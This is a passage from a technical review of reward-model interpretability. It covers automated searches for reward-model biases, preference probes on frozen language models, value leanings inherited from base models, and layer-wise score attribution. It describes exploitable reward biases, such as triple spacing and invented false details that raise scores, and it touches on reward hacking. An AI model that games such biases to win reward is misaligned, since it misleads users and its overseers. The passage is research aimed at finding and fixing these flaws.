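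Researchers can avoid using a rewriter by making the answers short enough to try all of them. They ask a value-laden question that calls for one word, then score every token in the vocabulary as the answer. This gives a complete ranking without sampling or choosing properties in advance. The "Love" and "Freedom" answers described earlier came from a search of this kind.

Researchers have run this search on ten recent open-source reward models. The rankings differed substantially between models, even those trained for similar objectives, so one reward model can't be assumed to encode the same values as another. The models also treated high-scoring and low-scoring words in systematically different ways, so one end of a ranking is a poor guide to the other. Rankings changed significantly with the question's framing, in ways that resemble human framing effects. A consistent scorer would, for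 example, rank words in roughly opposite orders when asked for the best thing in the world and the worst. The models also overvalued frequent words, and some had troubling biases about particular identity groups. These biases may be a side effect of harmlessness training, perhaps because the groups' names often occur in hostile prompts.

These results may not carry over well to ordinary answers. Labellers compare paragraphs and rarely single words, so the training data contain almost no evidence about how "justice" should score against "the". The scores are extrapolations, and a preference for common words may just be left over from pretraining, where common words are the likelier continuation. In a full answer, the final hidden state has to reflect hundreds of tokens, and the other words could outweigh or reverse the effect of any one word. Even the formatting effects above, which were measured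 on normal answers, change from one kind of prompt to another. I still think the search is useful, because it finds effects that nobody would have thought to test for. If the name of a group scores badly by itself, the natural next step is to compare full answers that differ only in the group named.

### Automated searches for biases

All the rewriting tests so far begin with a property that someone already suspected. Wang and colleagues automated the search for properties to test. For each of 20 topics, such as conspiracy theories or workplace emails, open language models answer a set of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model looks at the answers in order of score and proposes properties that the high-scoring ones share. The system then rewrites other answers to add each property, and records the average change in score and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet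 4.5, prefers the new version. A property counts as a bias if adding it raises the score but the judge prefers the version without it. The system keeps the best candidates, a language model writes variations on them, and the cycle repeats.

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them replicated on new prompts. One candidate was a preference for triple spaces between words. The system first proposed "typographical errors", based on one sampled answer that contained a typo. Typographical errors lowered the score, but two rounds of variation later the system reached extra spacing, which raised it. Triple spaces raised the scores of answers about politics by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time.

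Another candidate property was an invented quotation from a named official, in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader property of their own, adding specific but false details about the made-up event. This raised the score by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap predicts that people would choose the fabricated version 93% of the time, but the judge chose it 16% of the time. Many of the original answers were short statements that the model could not verify the event, so the reward model may be rewarding specific details that it cannot check.

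There are two reasons for caution about the rest of the list. First, the system mostly compares a rewrite with the original answer, which is the design that failed on typos. Its safeguards are instructions to leave existing mistakes alone and a requirement that at least two of three rewriters give a significant effect. That requirement is needed because results can depend heavily on the rewriter. Long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos raised the score by 6.37 with one rewriter, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the others. Second, the judge is a language model, and some of the "biases" it identifies are open to dispute. For example, some people would surely want an answer to suggest a mental health professional to a believer in a conspiracy theory if the topic is causing distress, but the list counts this as a bias.

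To see what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases for affirmative openings, section headers and lists by adding a bonus to the scores of answers that contained them, along with random noise. The proposal step often named the right property even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when only some of the sampled answers had the property, and it can't propose a property that never appears in them. The planted properties were also easy for any language model to propose. Finding no biases on a topic is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has none there.

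*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from individual pairs of answers instead. It trains a language model to read both answers and name the behaviours that made one score higher. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. Explanations that pass become the chosen examples for further training, and those that fail become the rejected ones. The best version passed both tests 48% of the time, against 36% for GPT-4o without this training and 21% for an older method with a fixed list of properties. If edits moved scores up or down at random, 25% would pass, so the best version does better than chance, but more than half of its explanations still fail.

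Passing the test is not conclusive either. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation is that the better answer invites the user to say which type of wave they mean. The rewriter added this invitation to the weaker answer, and the score rose by 2.5, but the invitation replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. Removing the invitation from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.3.

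He and colleagues used 50 pairs to derive six suspected biases of another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, polished wording, assertive phrasing and precise statements of uncertainty. The last two seem to conflict, so presumably each matters in different contexts. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they did not separately measure whether a judge dislikes the behaviour. The best evidence for the biases is that fine-tuning on pairs that penalise the six behaviours raised accuracy on a test of reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from extra training of any kind.

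### One effect, several possible mechanisms

A rewriting test measures how the score changes when the text changes, but different computations can produce the same change. This matters for the triple spaces, whose effect Wang and colleagues measured on all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37, for users who wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed, to −3.68, for workplace emails. The average was 0.07, so a test on a broad mixture of prompts could have missed the effect.

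The reward model may have learned to favour wide spacing in some contexts. Another possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that wide spacing makes text harder for the model to process and so weakens its detection of other features. Answers about conspiracy theories, consciousness and politics often contained refusals or disclaimers, and a reward model that penalises these would penalise them less if it barely detected them. Emails, scientific explanations and code are mostly real attempts at the task, and would lose credit for the same reason. If this explanation is right, the reward model has no preference about spacing, and training it to penalise triple spaces would not change its penalty on disclaimers.

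More rewrites, such as adding the spaces to good and bad answers on the same topic, could narrow this down. But establishing which computation the network uses requires checking its activations to see whether its response to a disclaimer weakens when the spaces are added.

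## Probes on pretrained models

Language models are pretrained on a lot of text in which people praise, complain about and correct one another's writing. Their activations may therefore already separate the answers people choose from those they reject, before any training on preference labels. If so, preference training would mostly have to find and weigh that information, as Riggs and Brinkmann suspected. To test whether the activations contain it, researchers freeze a language model, run both answers of a preference pair through it, and fit a small classifier to the hidden states.

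### Two probes that are really one

A probe can predict which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer from the answers' hidden states, $h_a$ and $h_b$. One design is a logistic regression on their difference, which predicts that people prefer $a$ with probability $\sigma(w\cdot(h_a-h_b))$. It has no constant term, so swapping the answers only flips the sign of $w\cdot(h_a-h_b)$. Another design classifies each answer separately as chosen or rejected, using $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, and then picks the answer with the higher score.

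The first probe seems to read a comparison, and the second a property of each answer. But

$$w\cdot(h_a-h_b) = w\cdot h_a - w\cdot h_b,$$

so the difference probe also scores each answer separately and subtracts. The constant $b$ cancels when the second probe ranks a pair, which means that with the same $w$ the two probes rank every pair identically. They can arrive at different weights, because they minimise different losses, but neither can represent a preference that the other cannot.

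The difference probe is also the Bradley-Terry model with the linear score $r = w\cdot h$. Fitting it to the last hidden state gives a reward model in which only the reward head is trained on preferences. Its accuracy is a baseline for fully trained reward models. If one of them does better on the same pairs, the improvement came from changing the network below the head.

No probe of this kind can detect circular preferences. If people chose $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$, no assignment of one score to each answer would fit all three choices. Finding such a pattern takes a nonlinear reader that sees both answers at once. (An ordinary reward model has the same blind spot.)

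### A weak signal in HH-RLHF

The best-controlled measurement comes from Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, whose third version appeared in November 2026. The frozen model is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an unusual design that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin averaged its hidden states over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, which gives a vector of 2,048 numbers for each of the four passes. The preference pairs come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where the two conversations in a pair are the same up to the final reply. Kirin fitted the probes on 32,000 pairs and tested them on 8,000 others, with these results for the last pass:

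| Method | Preferred reply picked (%) |
|---|---|
| Pick the longer reply | 51.8 |
| Logistic regression on length and the size of the hidden states | 52.9 |
| Linear probe trained on single replies | 60.8 |
| Linear probe trained on differences | 61.5 |
| Small nonlinear network, scoring each reply separately | 64.9 |
| Small nonlinear network, reading both replies together | 65.6 |

Each figure is uncertain by about one point either way. The two linear probes do about equally well, as the algebra suggests. Both clearly beat the simple rules, so they pick up more than length, although Kirin notes that they could still depend on length in subtler ways.

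The per-reply network beats the linear probe by 3.3 points. About one point of that comes from its input, a compressed version of the hidden states on which a linear probe reaches 62.5%. The rest suggests that some of the preference information in the hidden states does not lie along a single direction.

The last row is relevant to circular preferences and other effects that exist only when two replies are compared. The network that reads both replies leads the one that scores them separately by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4. Under a rule Kirin set before fitting either network, this result is inconclusive. The lead is −0.3 in a secondary comparison with all four passes and 0.0 in another on a different version of Ouro. Scoring replies one at a time therefore loses little, if anything, here, which is mildly reassuring for reward models because they can only score replies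 that way.

It is harder to say how far the probe's 61.5% accuracy falls short of a trained reward model's, because Kirin did not train one on the same pairs. The first version of the paper put trained reward models at 72–75%. It also claimed to beat them, but Kirin has withdrawn that claim. If the range is right for these data, the linear probe improves on guessing by about half as much as a reward model does. Averaging probably also lowers the probe's accuracy, because the average includes any earlier conversation that fits in the window, whereas a reward head reads only the last token.

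Most of this faint signal seems to come from pretraining rather than from Ouro-Thinking's later training. Under an earlier test procedure, which lowered all the accuracies, the difference probe reached 55.5% on the base model, 56.5% on the Thinking model and 57.0% on a version with additional reinforcement learning. Only the gap between the base model and the version with additional reinforcement learning was statistically significant.

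### How 95% became 65%

Version 1 of the same paper reported very different results. A nonlinear evaluator that took both replies as input scored 95.2%, the difference probe scored 84.5%, and a probe that labelled single replies scored 21.75%. Kirin concluded from the gap between the last two that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each one. All three numbers turned out to be wrong, because of errors that are easy to make in any test built on pairs.

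The 95.2% came from the order of the replies. Write $s(c,r)$ for the evaluator's score when the chosen reply comes first and $s(r,c)$ for its score when the chosen reply comes second, where a positive score favours whichever reply is first. Any such score splits into two parts:

$$s(c,r) = \tfrac12\big[s(c,r)-s(r,c)\big] + \tfrac12\big[s(c,r)+s(r,c)\big].$$

The first part depends on which reply is better, and the second depends only on a bias toward the first position. Version 1 always put the preferred reply first in the test. When Kirin reran the evaluator on all 8,552 test pairs, its accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of pairs, it chose whichever reply came first in both orders. Using the first part alone, it was right 64.7% of the time.

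Version 1 had included a check for order. Swapping the replies in 100 pairs moved the scores in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, which seemed fine. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the check could not detect a constant bonus for the first position. This bonus also came and went during training, which made test accuracy seem to peak after the second of five epochs and then collapse to 62.4%. Kirin credited a learning-rate schedule with stopping at the right moment. With each pair scored in both orders, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.3% and never collapsed.

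The 84.5% came from a leak between training and test data. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference $\Delta$ with label 1 and its negative $-\Delta$ with label 0. Version 1 split the data by row, so many test rows were negatives of training rows. Since $\sigma(-w\cdot\Delta) = 1-\sigma(w\cdot\Delta)$, a probe that has memorised one row also classifies the other correctly.

The same leak had the opposite effect on the single-reply probe. For 74% of the test replies, the training data contained the other reply in the pair, which had the opposite label and nearly the same text because the two replies share a conversation. The probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, so it scored far below chance. Version 1 had treated that score as its key finding. Keeping all rows from a pair on one side of the split fixes the leak. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language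 Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) also builds its data from rows of $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, to compare models before and after preference training, so the same precaution matters there.

Version 2 fixed both problems but understated the difference probe's accuracy. Its software cut long conversations at the end, the only place where the two members of a pair differ. As a result, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs became identical inputs, including 34 whose full texts were already identical. The probe gave each of these pairs a score of exactly zero, which the test counted as an error. The resulting accuracy was 56.5%, and counting each tie as half correct, with no other change, raises it to 60.6%. The third control is therefore to cut long conversations from the start and keep the end.

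These corrections make the third version's numbers credible, but only for one family of small models and one dataset with noisy labels. The nonlinear comparison is also limited, because the search selected the smallest width and the strongest regularisation available for both networks, so a wider search might find better settings.

### Larger models and easier pairs

*OR Else* (2026) reports a similar figure for another small model, a frozen, compressed Llama-3.2-1B with a nonlinear reward head of about a million parameters. After three epochs of training on 8,000 preference pairs, the model picked the preferred answer in 60–61% of those same pairs, so its accuracy on new pairs is unlikely to be higher.

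Frozen activations can do far better than this on other data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, later published at the AAAI 2026 conference, built reward models on frozen chat models with only 1,000 labelled pairs for each task. They ran the last token's hidden state through an existing sparse autoencoder and looked for dictionary directions that were active much more often on chosen answers than on rejected ones, or the reverse. They kept the top 128 of each kind, measured how far each hidden state lies along these 256 directions, and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score. On the chat model Gemma-2-9B-it, they compared several inputs to that network:

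| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-Teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the selected autoencoder features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Position along random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Position along the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The autoencoder contributes little to these accuracies. The unprocessed hidden state does as well or slightly better, and random directions score only two or three points lower, which suggests that the relevant information is spread widely enough for almost any large set of directions to capture most of it. The evidence for the selected directions is stronger when the reward model filters new training data for a policy. Policies trained on data filtered using these directions scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF, compared with 78.7% using the whole hidden state and 78.1%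 with no filter. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to features that generalize better to unfamiliar text, but with a test set of 1,000 pairs, a difference of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance.

The gap between 94% and 61% probably comes more from the pairs than from the method. SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming are about safety and TruthfulQA is about truth, so the chosen and rejected answers in each differ mainly in one property that language models are known to represent well. In HH-RLHF, the chosen reply is the one a crowdworker liked better, for any reason. The chat models had also been through post-training, which normally teaches them to recognise harmful requests. The TruthfulQA figure may be slightly inflated, because the researchers made about 2,500 pairs from a benchmark of 817 questions, and unless they split by question, the test pairs share questions with the training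 pairs.

Liu and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models on the same 1,000 labels with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it learns only small additions to a network's weights. The frozen model scored highest on TruthfulQA and beat most of the alternatives on the other two datasets. This comparison favours the frozen model, because 1,000 labels are enough to train a small head reasonably well but are very few for adjusting a model with nine billion parameters.

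*DiT-Reward* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison, using images. It adds a reward head to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and trains either the head alone or the whole network on the same preference data. Training only the head gave scores between 57.5% and 78.0% on four tests of human preference, and training the whole network added between 5.3 and 9.5 points. Head-only training achieved 44% of the full network's improvement over 50% on one test (ImageReward) and about 80% on two others. A smaller generator from the same family, trained in full, did roughly as well as the larger one with only its head trained, so a better pretrained model can make up for a good deal of preference training. It is an open question whether the proportions are similar for text.

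For text, the best evidence from large models comes from *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested models from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. The model reads both answers in one prompt that asks which is better, followed by a statement that the better one is Choice 1 or Choice 2. The probe reads the difference between the hidden states at "1" and at "2". As in the earlier method, this is a difference of two states, but each state comes after the model has seen both answers, so the model could already have compared them.

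On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human votes, these probes reached an F1 score of about 0.8 (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect). The human judges agreed with one another 80% of the time. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so random halves of the data share questions, but a leak of labels can't explain the score. A version of the probe that used no labels, and took the direction along which the differences varied most, did about equally well.

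Maiya and colleagues also trained probes on 5,000 examples of tasks such as judging summaries and picking sensible story endings. The probes outperformed the same models fine-tuned on the same examples, but the fine-tuned models had to write out their choice, so they were not reward models in the usual sense. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to do better than probes once there are enough labels.

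The probe's high accuracy did not show that the model uses the direction it found. Researchers removed that direction from the last token's activations at every layer, and the accuracy of the model's own verdicts barely changed (F1 changed by between −0.01 and +0.03). Other directions may carry similar information, or the probe may detect the model's reaction to a verdict already in the text.

"Weakly readable" is a fair description of broad human preference in small models that see one answer at a time, but it doesn't fit frozen language models in general. However, the large models differ from Ouro in several ways at once. Every model that Maiya and colleagues tested had been through post-training, usually including some form of preference learning, so their success can't be credited to pretraining alone. MT-Bench also compares chatbots of quite unequal ability, which makes many of its choices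 easy. The missing experiment is a per-answer probe on a large base model, using HH-RLHF or similarly messy data and Kirin's three controls.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains linear heads on frozen vision-language models, using edited captions instead of human labels. It finds that a head with higher accuracy on preference pairs is not necessarily better at picking the best of a policy's samples.

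### Values that come with the starting model

If a reward model gets much of its knowledge from pretraining, it may also get leanings that nobody expressed in a preference label. The "Love" and "Freedom" reward models described earlier suggested this, but that evidence covered only two models and one question. Christian and colleagues followed up by studying ten leading reward models from RewardBench, six built on Llama and four on Gemma.

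They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst, and ranked one-word answers by score. They sorted the words with a psychology dictionary that distinguishes agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "ability") from communion (relationships, as in "family" and "friends"). For the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect something like values. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43), so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

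These preferences are relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33) among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. That looks more like a bias toward certain words than a value, so the results for agency and communion are stronger evidence of a difference in values.

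The same split appears before any reward training. Christian and colleagues ranked agency and communion nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give them when asked for the best or worst thing. Llama favoured agency nouns for the best thing and Gemma favoured communion nouns, and these preferences reversed for the worst thing. The pattern held in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained models.

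They also treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward. The raw log ratio of probabilities works badly for this, because it is dominated by words that neither model would say. If one model gives a junk token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other $10^{-9}$, the log ratio is 6.9, more than for any sensible answer. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

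$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p),$$

where $p$ is the probability under Gemma and $q$ under Llama. A word that goes from 20% to 40% now scores 0.21, and the junk token scores practically nothing. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the measure recovered all ten.

The weighted score was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size. The weighting may explain some of that growth, because a model that is nearly certain of one answer gives that word a large weight, and larger models may be more certain.

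Most of the ten reward models also differ in their data and training, so these results don't prove that the starting model causes the difference between them. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 of Skywork's preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and did not close. The Gemma-based model had come to give higher scores to some agency words, such as "choice", and the Llama-based one to some communion words, such as "families".

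Further runs used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap with the other two remained at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences, although their training method is designed to preserve the language model's original abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

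The training runs are the strongest part of the evidence, but they used LoRA on small models, and full fine-tuning might erase more. The amount of data needed could also depend a lot on the topic of the preference pairs, since comparisons of coding answers contain almost no information about love and freedom. Fewer pairs might be enough if they were about values.

If two reward models trained on the same labels rank love and freedom differently, they can't both exactly encode the labellers' preferences. Both rankings may be reasonable, since people also disagree about this. But the choice of Llama or Gemma as the base model partly determined the ranking before any labeller was consulted.

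### A model's own choices

Some "preference" probes predict the language model's own choices and don't involve human labels. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered models pairs of tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a piece of fiction, and recorded which one the model carried out. They used these choices to calculate a utility for each task, then fitted a linear probe to predict it from the activations at the end of the task's text. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

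These correlations are not comparable with Kirin's 61.5%. The signal should be clearer here because the model's choice is an output of the same network, so whatever determines it must be somewhere in the activations. A crowdworker's choice may depend on things the network never represented, or on a lapse of attention.

The direction also affects behaviour. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As they varied the strength from strongly negative to strongly positive, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Maiya and colleagues found no such influence for their probes, but they removed a direction instead of adding one, and adding a direction can have an effect even if removing it does not.

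A further experiment separates the model's preferences from human preferences. With no special instructions, the probe rated benign tasks above harmful ones, but when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe rated harmful tasks higher. A probe for human preference should give the same ratings under both prompts, because what people want from an answer does not change when a model is told to play a villain. A probe whose ratings reverse with the character would be a poor substitute for a reward model, even if it predicts the model's choices well.

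The two kinds could still be connected. Christian and colleagues traced some leanings in reward models to pretraining. These began as the language model's own tendencies and ended up in scores meant to represent people, but the researchers leave open how this happens inside the network. A first test would be to find the direction for a base model's own choices and check whether it still predicts scores in a reward model built on that base, after accounting for what the preference labels favour.

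## Splitting the score along the reward head

Gilg and colleagues had to fit a probe to find a preference direction in a language model. A reward model already has such a direction in $w_r$, the weight vector of the reward head that produces its score. Researchers can use $w_r$ to split a score into each layer's contribution, without labels or training, and so look for where in the network a preference arises.

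### The score as a sum

Every transformer layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each token separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measure what each sublayer contributes by using the fact that it reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original. At the last token of a network with $L$ layers, the final vector is therefore

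$$h = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\,(a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers in layer $\ell$. Taking the dot product with $w_r$ term by term gives

$$r = w_r\cdot e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\,(w_r\cdot a_\ell + w_r\cdot m_\ell) + b.$$

Each term is one component's contribution to the score.

Here is an example with two dimensions, two layers, $w_r = (1,2)$ and $b=0$:

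| Component | Vector it adds | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| Layer 2 | (1, 2) | 5 | 10 |

The final vector is $(4,3)$, and $w_r\cdot(4,3)=10$, the sum of the contributions.

Real models complicate this split by normalising $h$ before applying the head. Llama models divide $h$ by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and multiply each entry by a learned gain. The gains can be folded into $w_r$, but the divisor depends on all the contributions together. In the example, leaving out the gains, the root mean square of $(4,3)$ is 3.54, so the score is $10/3.54 = 2.83$. Deleting only layer 1's vector changes the final vector to $(2,2)$, whose root mean square is 2. The score then rises to $6/2 = 3$, even though layer 1 contributed a positive amount.

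### Where the preference appears

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, April 2026) presents an open-source library that applies this algebra to reward models, and tests it on two of them using about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has an ordinary reward head, while ArmoRM computes 19 separate scores and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Both are built on 8B Llama models and have 32 layers.

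The library's Reward Lens is the running total in the example. After each layer $\ell$, it computes $w_r\cdot h_\ell + b$ for both answers and subtracts one from the other. Nadaf records the depth at which this gap first reaches half its final size, with the right sign. The table gives the average depth as a fraction of the network, its standard deviation across pairs, and the average final gap in each model's own units.

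| Category | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |

In Skywork, the preference appears at about 0.90 of the model's depth, around layer 29, in every category. In ArmoRM, it appears earlier and at much less consistent depths. Nadaf thinks this reflects ArmoRM's more complicated head.

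The ArmoRM depths may instead reflect how the lens measures the score. ArmoRM has no single $w_r$, so the library uses the plain average of the 19 directions, although the model weights them differently for each prompt. The lens therefore doesn't measure ArmoRM's actual score. If the two answers hardly differ along this substitute direction, small fluctuations in early layers can reach half of the final gap. The table is consistent with this: across all four categories, a smaller final gap in ArmoRM goes with an earlier depth, and the smallest gap has the largest spread. Four categories are too few to confirm the explanation, but the ArmoRM depths are weak evidence about how that model forms preferences.

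Component attribution splits each step of the running total into attention and MLP parts. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three categories that Nadaf tabulates. In Skywork, the two MLPs before it were among the top ten nearly as often. On one helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91.

This result is not independent of the late depths at which the gap opens. By definition, the running total changes at each layer by the sum of that layer's two contributions, so if the gap opens in the last few layers, those layers must also have large contributions.

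Nadaf's library also leaves out the final normalisation when it reads the middle layers. Nadaf says this makes no practical difference to the depths, but gives no figures for the comparison.

### Contribution and cause

A component's contribution measures how much it added along $w_r$. Removing the component can change the score by a different amount, because later layers take its output as input. Suppose layer 2 in the example adds $(1,2)$ only when layer 1's output is in the stream. Leaving normalisation aside, removing layer 1 then lowers the total from 10 to 1, a drop of 9, although layer 1's contribution is only 4.

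The contribution of 4 is called the direct effect, and the other 5, which comes through layer 2, is the indirect effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes how to measure the direct effect by experiment. The experiment replaces a component's output with its output from another run, but only just before the final normalisation, so the change affects no later layer. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) had already found that experiments on direct effects reproduced its readings along the output matrix, except for differences in magnitude.

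Activation patching measures the total effect. Nadaf runs the reward model on both answers, then runs it again on the preferred answer with one sublayer's output replaced by its output for the rejected answer, and records how far the score falls. Doing this for all 64 sublayers takes about 30 minutes per pair, against ten seconds for attribution, and Nadaf did it for one pair in each of three categories. If attribution were a good guide to causes, the sublayers with the largest contributions would also have the largest patching effects. These are the rank correlations between the two, ignoring signs:

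| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution did not predict patching effects in either model, and in Skywork the relationship was if anything reversed. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the largest patching effects came from the MLPs of the first two layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the attention of the first layer (6.09), while the late MLPs had almost no effect. Nadaf presents this as the paper's main finding and explains it by redundancy, since other components can make up for a missing late MLP but nothing downstream can repair damage to the early layers.

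Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because its output goes straight to the normalisation and the head. Swapping that output at the last token must change $w_r\cdot h$ by exactly the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two answers. If Nadaf ranked components by the library's default measure, that difference should be the 5.60 above. A patching effect near zero contradicts that figure.

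The most likely cause is how the library handles answers of different lengths. It copies activations position by position from the start of the text and stops where the shorter text ends, so when the lengths differ it doesn't make the swap whose effect attribution predicts. If the rejected answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer keeps its own activations. Changes to the last MLP's activations at other tokens can no longer affect the score, so the measured effect is zero whatever the MLP contributed. If the rejected answer is longer, the last token receives activations from the middle of an unrelated sentence.

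The early layers have the opposite problem. Attribution counts only what a sublayer wrote at the last token, but the patch replaces its output across the whole answer. The two answers in a RewardBench pair usually differ throughout, so patching the first MLP combines the word embeddings of one text with the first-layer processing of another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* recommends inputs that are ideally identical except for one key detail, so that the effect of a patch can be traced to that detail. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average score gap between two helpfulness answers. A patch that only made the network process the preferred answer as if it were the rejected one should not lower the score by much more than the gap between them, so this patch probably scrambled the network's representation of the text.

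It is also hard to say how typical the six pairs are. The 64 sublayers of a pair affect one another, so treating them as 64 separate observations makes the correlations look more certain than they are. A few extreme values also affect the correlations. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation is +0.42, but the rank correlation is only +0.125.

Weak agreement between attribution and patching is not unusual in language models, even with better-matched inputs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by its own attribution method and by patching, on 200 examples of a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.39. About 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise, which lowers the correlation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models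 Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared patching effects in two robot-control models with a gradient-based estimate that takes less compute, and found no significant correlation in one of them. A low correlation in reward models would therefore not be surprising, but the reversed correlation in Skywork needs to be tested in a better experiment before other work relies on it.

Attribution is sometimes a better tool than patching. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses attribution to look for the attention heads that resolve contradictions between examples in a prompt. Patching would wrongly pick out heads that only detect a contradiction, because patching them removes the need to resolve it.

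Gilg and colleagues ran a well-matched patching experiment on Gemma-3-27B. They asked the model to choose between two tasks, then replaced its activations at the end of the user's turn with those from a prompt that listed the same tasks in the opposite order. Patching any one layer from 28 to 34 reversed the choice more than half the time. Patching layer 24 or earlier, or layer 35, almost never did, although a probe could still decode the preference from layers well past 35. To compare patching with attribution in a reward model, one could use two answers that differ in a single word, where both words have the same number of tokens, and patch only the last token.

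### Does preference really form late?

The lens projects every layer's activations onto $w_r$, a direction learned for the last layer. If the middle layers represent the same information along other directions, the lens will miss it until later layers move it onto $w_r$.

This problem also occurs in language models when researchers apply the final output matrix to the middle layers, a method called the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The hidden states drift from layer to layer, so a matrix made for the last layer gives inaccurate predictions when applied to earlier ones. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained an affine map for each layer, $A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell$, so that the resulting predictions matched the model's final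 output as closely as possible. With this "tuned lens", they could read predictions from much earlier layers.

For a reward model, the same remedy would be very cheap. Reading a translated state along $w_r$ gives

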